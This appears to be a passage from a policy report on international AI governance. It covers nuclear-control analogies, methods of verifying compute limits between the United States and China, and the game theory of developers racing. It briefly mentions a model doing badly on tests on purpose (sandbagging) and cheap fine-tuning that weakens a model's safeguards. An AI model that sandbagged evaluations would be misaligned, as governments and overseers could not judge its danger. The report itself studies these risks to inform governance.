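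The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that requires a state to report on much more of its nuclear industry, starting with its uranium mines, and lets inspectors visit more places. It allows the IAEA to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. But states may decline to sign the protocol. According to the American Nuclear Society, it was in force in 136 states in the early 2020s, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

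The inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them examine two waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, reported the country to the Security Council. The Board can also cut off technical help and recommend that the agency's full membership suspend a state's rights, but only the Council and individual governments can impose sanctions. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Carnegie Endowment researchers count this as a notable failure, though they consider the agency's overall record of exposing violations impressive.

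An AI inspectorate could miss a data centre that a government had hidden, as Iraq hid its enrichment equipment. Governments could also do nothing about an illegal training run that inspectors did find. This is quite likely if the offender is the United States or China, since each could veto any Security Council action. An agency with the IAEA's powers would fall well short of the centralised control that Washington rejects. It would also be of limited use unless governments agreed on penalties in advance, such as the automatic trade restrictions in the 2023 certification plan.

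### The Baruch Plan

The United States itself once proposed a far stronger authority. In March 1946 American consultants, guided largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an international body with a worldwide monopoly on most of the important work in atomic energy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that they relied less on inspection than on having this body own the plants and materials needed for a bomb. They also wanted it to do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts, they thought a body confined to enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats. The UN's AI Panel has much the same limitation today.

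Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, took most of this plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that the monopoly would make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would obviously be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. The authority would license and inspect safer activities, such as most research. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them. He dismissed objections as "narrow sovereignty, which is today's phrase for yesterday's isolation".

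Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and enforcing the ban afterwards. Each plan left one side exposed. Baruch's let the Americans keep their bombs while the Soviet Union opened itself to outside control. Under Gromyko's, the Americans, who feared Soviet troops in Europe, would have to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviets were complying.

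Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any majority vote. It was also building its own bomb. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to follow its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible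 or even desirable.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", with several causes besides the veto clause. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had itself lost whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on a single case, especially one in which the Soviet side is poorly documented. But the problem of sequence seems likely to recur, because a leading state won't give up its advantage before controls exist, and its rival won't accept controls that preserve that advantage.

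On sovereignty, American officials now sound more like the Soviet diplomat than like Baruch. One reason may be that the Americans of 1946 had grounds to expect their atomic monopoly to be short. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, had warned that other countries would catch up within three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Trump administration apparently expects to stay ahead in AI, so it would have less reason to trade its lead for an international authority.

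Governments settled for much less. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957, when three states already had the bomb. It did not take over any country's mines or reactors, and its founders wanted it to promote nuclear energy as well as guard against military use. Its first rules covered only research and small power reactors, and its inspectors made their first visit in 1962. States concluded the first comprehensive safeguards agreements only in 1972. Hatz reports the argument that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. If AI follows a similar course, the United States and China may find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous systems from third parties than on limiting their own.

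### Aviation and CERN

An international body can check governments without inspecting companies, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does. It audits whether a state's laws and regulators put common standards into practice, but it does not audit airlines. According to the Carnegie researchers, ICAO publishes the results of safety audits but shares the results of security audits only among governments. An AI body could do the same, since a public list of weak points in a laboratory's security would help thieves.

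ICAO's standards are effective because its members are supposed to close their airspace to airlines that break them. The International Maritime Organization has also had compulsory audits since 2016, but it has almost no means of enforcement. ICAO's approach could therefore be a model for certifying national AI regulators, as the 2023 certification plan proposed, but a country can turn away aircraft much more easily than software.

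Banking may be a better comparison for AI. In 1989 the G7 countries, including the United States, set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. It has no founding treaty, but it rates countries on their laws, and private banks tend to do less business with those on its blacklist. Investors and chip suppliers might respond to an AI blacklist in the same way. The United States evidently accepts such international pressure when it helps to write the list. The danger is that China and its partners could draw up a rival list.

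CERN shows how countries can share the cost of expensive research. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge sees a parallel with frontier models, which he expected to cost tens of billions of dollars per training run within a decade. But CERN's members can share their results because particle physics has little military use. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which America's allies gain access according to how much they pay. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

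Even a joint laboratory that worked only on safety could be sensitive. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Rival AI powers could probably share simple safety tools well before they could share a laboratory.

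### Is AI enough like nuclear material?

Critics of an IAEA for AI usually compare plutonium with trained models, while defenders compare plutonium with chips. Both comparisons are fair, but they support different conclusions about the proposal.

| | Fissile material | Trained AI model | Advanced AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Only with a leading-edge factory |
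| Who controls it? | States, in the early decades | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Unclear in the 1940s, mainly electricity and medicine since | Throughout the economy | High, but tied to AI computing |
| How fast does it change? | Hardly at all | Within months | A new generation every year or two |
| How much is dangerous? | 8 kg for plutonium | No agreed measure | No agreed number |
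| How can outsiders find it? | Radiation, traces in the environment | Very difficult | Large data centres and their power use |

The biggest weakness in the comparison with nuclear safeguards is that AI models can be copied. Material accounting can reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the theft leaves a gap in the accounts. It cannot work for finished models, because a thief can copy one without removing the original.

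AI's lack of a fixed threshold is nearly as serious a problem. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, and the IAEA has used the same planning figure for decades. By contrast, if AI efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. That would be like the significant quantity of plutonium shrinking from 8 kg to 300 g. An agency that took fifteen years to reach comprehensive agreements could keep up only if its members let it revise the threshold quickly, and governments resist delegating that kind of power.

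Zaidi and Dafoe point to a less familiar difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, further warheads add little, so it can accept a limit without losing much. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI beyond which further advances add little, so a country that accepted a limit would have to worry about what it was giving up.

Private ownership seems a weaker objection, because chemical weapons inspectors already visit private plants. But companies do lobby to protect their trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason in the 1990s. AI's civilian value also means that every restriction on it gives up more benefit than the equivalent nuclear restriction.

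Critics often add that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about the danger of AI. This is true, though the Baruch Plan failed despite the shared fear of 1946. Belfield replies that independent tests of AI models can provide evidence about the danger, so an agency could start with testing before governments agree on how large the risk is.

Chips are the strongest part of the nuclear comparison. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips were less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. Controls on these chips could therefore leave almost all other computing unaffected. Countries also can't usefully stockpile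 them for long because each generation soon falls behind, so a supplier can do real harm by cutting off a customer's future deliveries.

Still, a chip is more like the machinery that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it is not used up and can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day. Counting chips would tell inspectors where the computing capacity is, but they would need other methods to learn how it is being used. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. That is a reasonable hope for large training runs, but verifying hardware would do little about models that have already leaked.

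### Four linked institutions

Belfield's own plan divides the work of the nuclear regime among separate institutions and uses access to chips to hold them together:

- National regulators would require developers to assess the risks before a frontier training run, secure their models against theft, report on large data centres and pass independent tests before release.
- An International AI Agency would turn national rules into common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI.
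- A Secure Chips Agreement would play the part of the NPT. Its members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to a country that failed the Agency's standards.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out frontier training runs together.

A company that broke the national rules would lose the right to accumulate advanced chips, and a country that tolerated violations could no longer import them. Belfield would start with a register of chips, which could rely on reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The Agency could begin by checking whether developers had published the safety policies they promised, and would leave inspections of data centres until last.

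When he wrote the plan in September 2024, he expected the Agency to grow out of the AI summits and a network of government safety institutes. The summits have since moved away from safety, and Washington now opposes global governance of AI. Only the Agency clearly conflicts with that position. The rest of the plan would be easier for American officials to accept, because the chip agreement builds on export controls they already use and the United States would lead the joint project.

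China is the larger difficulty. Belfield thinks an Agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the export controls, the general rivalry and fears of espionage. But an Agency without China could not reassure China and the American allies about each other. Refusing chips to outsiders also gives them a reason to smuggle chips or build their own chip industry, and they may resent the division between haves and have-nots, as many states do in the NPT. Belfield expects smuggling to stay small and a rival chip industry to take years. He accepts that the plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

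His case for the joint project is the least secure. He ranks it against a private and a national project on seven qualities and places it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

### Several bodies or one

Nuclear governance has always relied on more than one organisation. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the NPT sets out states' commitments, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement of 48 states, coordinates export controls. Washington and Moscow also had a hotline and, later, bilateral arms treaties. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" are asking for one part of this system and may be taking the rest for granted.

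The Carnegie Endowment researchers favour several bodies for AI because different tasks need different members. A scientific panel benefits from including every country, export controls need only the suppliers, and a crisis hotline can work with two countries. Some of these can start without a treaty, and so without a US Senate vote. Having several bodies also partly addresses the American fear of centralised power.

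Offering technology in return for restraint works less well when countries have other suppliers. The NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology succeeded partly because states had no alternative. The Carnegie researchers warn that if Western governments attach strict safety conditions to advanced AI, developing countries may turn to China instead. Competing inspectorates would be worse, because each bloc could certify its own developers and distrust the other's certificates. Overlapping bodies could handle research, standards, aid and emergency warnings quite well, but a limit on American and Chinese training runs would need a single set of checks that both governments trusted.

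## Can an AI agreement be verified without exposing secrets?

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping to a limit on AI. The best proof is in the other side's model weights, training data and code, which are also its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) looked for ways to verify compliance without exposing such secrets, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions that included rapid progress in algorithms and heavy use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. It concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible.

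### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above a compute threshold until outsiders have reviewed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the checking into parts. Inspectors must confirm that the runs a developer declares match its description of them. They must account for the other work in known data centres, so that no spare chips remain for a secret run. They must also make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent inspections of declared sites achieve little if it can build an undeclared one.

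An annual limit on growth needs all of this and an accurate total. If compute may at most double each year, inspectors have to measure everything a developer runs, including its experiments, in two successive years. If each total could be 10 per cent too high or too low, a measured doubling could mean true growth anywhere from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold. Errors that stayed the same from year to year would cancel out, but a developer that was cheating would hide a little more compute each year.

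If both countries agreed to shared safety tests of every frontier model, for example of its ability to help make biological weapons, each would need to know that the other had tested the model it actually uses and had not tampered with the test. Each would also need to believe the result, which may be harder. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly, and techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince outsiders. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Governments could therefore confirm that a test was run properly and still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

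### How large a secret training run would be

Take a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that this one achieves 40 per cent of its top speed. The run then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

The developer would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so this site would draw about 29 MW. They found that satellite surveillance is reliable above 10 MW, so outsiders would normally see the site.

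Whether an AI agreement can be verified without exposing secrets depends heavily on the compute threshold it sets. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Ceiling (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes, and it would be difficult to conceal |
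| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Yes, unless the operator works hard to conceal it |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | Not reliably |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | Almost certainly not |

The 2023 plans for international licensing and for a single world laboratory both set a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which no one could police by satellite. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can apply that threshold because it can demand documents from companies that sell in Europe, but a rival government can't count on getting them.

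### The available methods

No single method covers every check, so most researchers would combine several.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Who must cooperate | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain records | Who owns a chip and roughly where it is | Customers and stocks of chips | Chip designers, manufacturers and owners | Records could start now; remote location checks need trials |
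| Power and site monitoring | That a large data centre exists | Its place and size | Nobody for satellites; utilities for power records | Usable now for large sites |
| Records of computation | That declared work ran and little time is unexplained | Possibly weights, data and code | Developers, data-centre operators and a trusted site for reruns | Research stage |
| Mechanisms in or beside chips | What a chip ran, or that it stayed within a limit | Little if the device is secure, a great deal if it is not | Chip designers and both governments | Some features exist; treaty-grade versions do not |
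| On-site inspection | How many chips are present and whether they are switched on | Layout, equipment and perhaps neighbouring activities | The host government and the operator | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That insiders know of a violation | Whatever the insider discloses | Staff, and a government willing to protect them | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Following the chips

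In a chip registry, the manufacturer gives each advanced chip a unique identifier, the seller records the buyer, and every later owner reports any transfer. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes adding random audits to check that the chips are where they are recorded to be. New chips are easy to count because few companies can make them. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need.

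Chips already in circulation are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips could do more than thirty runs of the size in the example at once, although they are presumably scattered among many owners. Smugglers have some of them. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers, which the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025.

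A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the key as the main weak point, because anyone who extracts it can fake the location.

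*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's CSET, judges these timed signals, backed by physical inspections, to be the best way to check chips' locations. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and proposes that a trusted third party run the servers. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's significant shortcomings have had too little attention.

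The US Congress is considering location checks on chips in the Chip Security Act, which may become part of the annual defence bill. The checks are meant to enforce export controls against China, but an agreement with China could use many of the same methods. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said company representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

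Nvidia publicly objects to putting "backdoors" (secret ways in) or "kill switches" (remote off-switches) in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supporting the bill of the same name, replies that the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch. Suspicion that chips contain such features would be much stronger under an international agreement, because a rival government would help choose the verification mechanism.

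### Finding the buildings

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

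Electricity records offer a second clue, since a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide, so investigators looking for a small site would have a long list of candidates. They would also need utilities to hand over the records, which a government hiding a site could forbid.

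Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000-chip site in the example. A determined state might therefore be able to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, though such a run is conspicuous when a company does it openly. As thresholds drop, they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other parts of an inspection system.

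### Accounting for what the chips did

Researchers usually propose compute accounting as a way to check how chips are being used. The operator logs each job and saves copies of the model during training. For each file, it gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if the file were changed. Later the inspectors pick a few stretches of work at random. The operator hands over the files, the inspectors check them against the strings, and a trusted computer repeats that stretch of training. If the outcome matches, the declared work almost certainly took place.

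The inspectors then add up the chip-hours. The run in the example uses 29,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or about 70 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours available over the same 100 days. If the inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 12 million remain, far too few for the forbidden run. A company with a million chips has 2.4 billion, so the same 5 per cent gap would leave 120 million unexplained, more than enough for the run. Inspectors would have to account for over 97 per cent of that company's computing to rule out one secret run, so they need the most precise accounting for the largest developers.

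Sensors outside the chip could help narrow the gap, because the operator can't falsify their readings through software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23 hours. He built a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second intervals in which the chip was training a small model, including training he tried to disguise. Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of forbidden work, did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises.

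This result is promising but far from a working inspection system. The monitor depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work, and an operator who corrupts them can make the monitor miss training without any warning. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at a site of 100,000 produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips.

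Measuring how much a chip has computed is harder than recognising what kind of work it did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit hidden work only weakly. They also found that even if inspectors had considerable extra access, hidden work could still use about 6 per cent of a machine's capacity. For the company with a million chips, that is enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations.

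### Checks inside and beside the chip

Checks on the chip itself would be the most informative. Some recent AI chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps code and data encrypted against outsiders while a program runs. It also issues a signed statement identifying the program. Two parties can use it to run a test they have both approved without seeing each other's files. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would withstand attacks by every state, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies it as needing more research before regulators could rely on it.

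Another obstacle is that China would have to trust statements signed by Nvidia chips, and the United States those signed by Huawei chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Any new feature would also take years to reach a large share of the chips in use.

They therefore prefer separate devices, such as monitors on the network cables between chips. These can be simple enough to make in an older factory while both governments watch, and might take only months to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues agree that operators could add some of these devices to existing chips, but warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing monitors where a whole data centre connects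 to the outside world. This requires far fewer devices but captures only the data that enters and leaves the centre.

Another option is to restrict the hardware so that inspectors have less to monitor. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years. Two years later, in November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the secure monitoring firmware needed for trustworthy readings from a chip still did not exist.

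A device that can confirm compliance can sometimes also enforce it by refusing to run a forbidden job. This makes the agreement stronger, but whoever controls the device could use it to coerce a rival or shut down its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

On-site inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none leave. If they can't tell what some of the chips are doing, they can ask the operator to switch those chips off and check that they stay off. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin inspections immediately, and that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the nuclear agency's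 tools as a possible model.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman argues that inspectors should instead come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors can. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. But surprise visits are the most intrusive, because the host has no time to put away things that are secret but legal.

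Whistleblower programmes could also start quickly. A government or inspectorate would give employees a confidential channel, a narrow list of violations to report, and protection from retaliation, including by their own state. A run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to ready, but they can't say how well whistleblowing would work because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Reporting would probably be uneven, since an engineer in China would face greater danger than one in California. Beijing might therefore learn more about American companies than Washington would about Chinese ones.

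Intelligence agencies will look for violations whether or not an agreement allows it. But their findings are hard to use in public, because a government that explains how it knows about a violation may lose its source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without that explanation.

### Why a compute threshold becomes less useful

The example assumed that all 29,000 chips sit together, but developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Six such groups would be enough for the example, and each site would use only about half the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will soon lose little efficiency, so they design their checks for small data centres as well as large ones. Distributed training is also the main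 reason to track chips instead of buildings, since a chip registry can show that one company owns all six groups.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem. At the illustrative 3-fold yearly gain used earlier, the number of chips in the example would fall from 29,000 to about 1,100 after three years, and faster chips would reduce it further. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, inspectors would have to look for sites that are much harder to find.

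A threshold on initial training also doesn't count the compute used afterwards. Developers now spend large amounts of compute on having a trained model practise tasks and rewarding its successes, and on giving it more time to think when people use it. Both can make a model much more capable without another large initial run. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed sets a separate ceiling for the practice stage, a tenth of the one for initial training. That stage is harder to recognise, however, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

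Some dangerous changes to a model need so little compute that no compute threshold could catch them. Gomes cites research in which about ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to weaken a model's safeguards.

### Trading secrets for assurance

Greater certainty requires closer access. A satellite image shows little more than a building. A power meter shows when the chips are busy, from which a competitor may infer that a new model is on the way. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the model, the code and some of the data, which are nearly everything a thief would want. For armed forces, even a data centre's address may be sensitive. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments start keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment now, so that later inspections expose less.

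Engineers have tried to design checks that reveal only their result. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Harack and colleagues want to answer harder questions in a neutral data centre, which both governments would build, inspect and guard together:

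1. Hardware in the developer's own data centre produces commitments for all the code and data used there.
2. The developer sends encrypted copies of the files to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier commitments, so the developer can't substitute a harmless model.
4. The other government runs its tests on the real files.
5. Only the result leaves, for example "no run exceeded the threshold" or "the model failed the biology test".

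The developer keeps its weights secret, and the tester keeps its questions secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The same arrangement could work for all three rules, since the computers could check the size of a run, add up a year's compute or test a finished model.

But both governments would have to trust the building and everything in it. It would hold both countries' best models, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for espionage. The tester might also use the tests to extract secrets, so the developer's government would want proof that they do only what the tester claims. Even twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility among a million, so the agreement would have to limit both the number and the kind of questions.

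A bare "no" could also start a dispute that nobody can settle. The accused government might say the test was faulty but couldn't prove this without opening the files it wanted to protect. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of using human judgment when automated checks give unclear results. That would make the system fairer but bring back some of the exposure the design was meant to avoid.

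AI in civilian data centres is easier to verify than AI in weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, only limited verification of AI in weapons will be possible, because these devices move around and armies guard them closely.

### How soon, and the case against

The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on verification mechanisms built into hardware. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility". The Board was more confident about a simpler system, which it considered already technically feasible. Developers would announce large runs in advance, and cloud companies would confirm the announcement before providing the chips. But this system would not expose a government that controls its own data centres and wants to cheat.

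Harack and colleagues allow months for simple external devices and five years for a full system. These estimates are compatible because building a monitor is quick compared with installing monitors across millions of chips, protecting them from skilled attackers and persuading two rivals to trust them. Baker and colleagues set no date. They identify six largely independent sources of assurance and find a plausible answer to every obstacle they considered, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical sources until there is substantial progress.

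Sceptics doubt that time and money would be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutrons from a warhead, which independent experts can check against an objective standard. AI has no comparable test that reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. This objection is strong against shared safety tests but weaker against compute limits, because chips, electricity and operations are physical quantities. However, an agreement that counts operations is useful only to the extent that the count indicates danger, and it is becoming a less reliable indicator.

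Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal, commercial and political obstacles, any of which could stop an inspection system before technical problems do. Companies on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Chip makers would bear much of the cost of tracking, while firms such as Amodo, the hardware company behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, stand to gain if governments decide that verification is possible.

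Certainty may be too high a standard for verification. An agreement between the United States and China could begin by covering frontier-scale training runs at declared sites, using chip records, satellites, inspectors and whistleblowers. A secret run would still be possible, but the expense and risk could deter developers from attempting one. Keeping a fixed capability out of reach is harder. If efficiency keeps improving 3-fold a year, then after five years of work on verification a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 120 chips, which would nearly fit in one shipping container. A limit that rises with the frontier avoids most of this problem, although it requires more exact accounting each year.

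## Can frontier developers coordinate without an international authority?

Inspectors could tell a developer that its rivals were cheating, but they couldn't give it a reason to slow down. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted a new organisation to back any limit on the growth of frontier AI. No such organisation exists and Washington opposes creating one, so developers have had to rely on voluntary promises.

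### Why a developer that wants to slow down may still race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, two chief executives can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing.

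An agreement helps only if breaking it carries a penalty. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a breach and F the penalty, measured on the same scale as the payoffs. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and an average of 4 − pF by racing, so A does better by slowing only if pF is greater than 1. The same condition applies if B races, because A then gets 0 by slowing and an average of 1 − pF by racing. If detection is certain, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough. If outsiders would notice only one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4, which is A's entire payoff from racing while B slows.

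Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without a formal penalty. If B would respond to a breach by racing in every later round, A gets 4 in the round when it breaches and 1 in each round after that, instead of 3 every round. Slowing is then at least as good for A if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this fails if one round can decide the contest, which is the worry about recursive self-improvement, where AI models build their own successors. A developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead has little reason to fear retaliation.

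The result changes if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because an unsafe model would harm its own developer too. A then prefers to slow if B slows (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Once both have slowed, neither gains by racing, so they need no penalty, but they do need to trust each other. If A thinks B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so slowing is better when q is more than one half.

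If rivals believe a warning about catastrophic risk, it can partly substitute for a penalty on racing. Outside evaluators can also help by raising each developer's confidence in the others. But developers may disagree about the danger. An executive who thinks catastrophe is unlikely still expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, and a more worried competitor who knows this has good reason not to slow down first.

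### The antitrust problem

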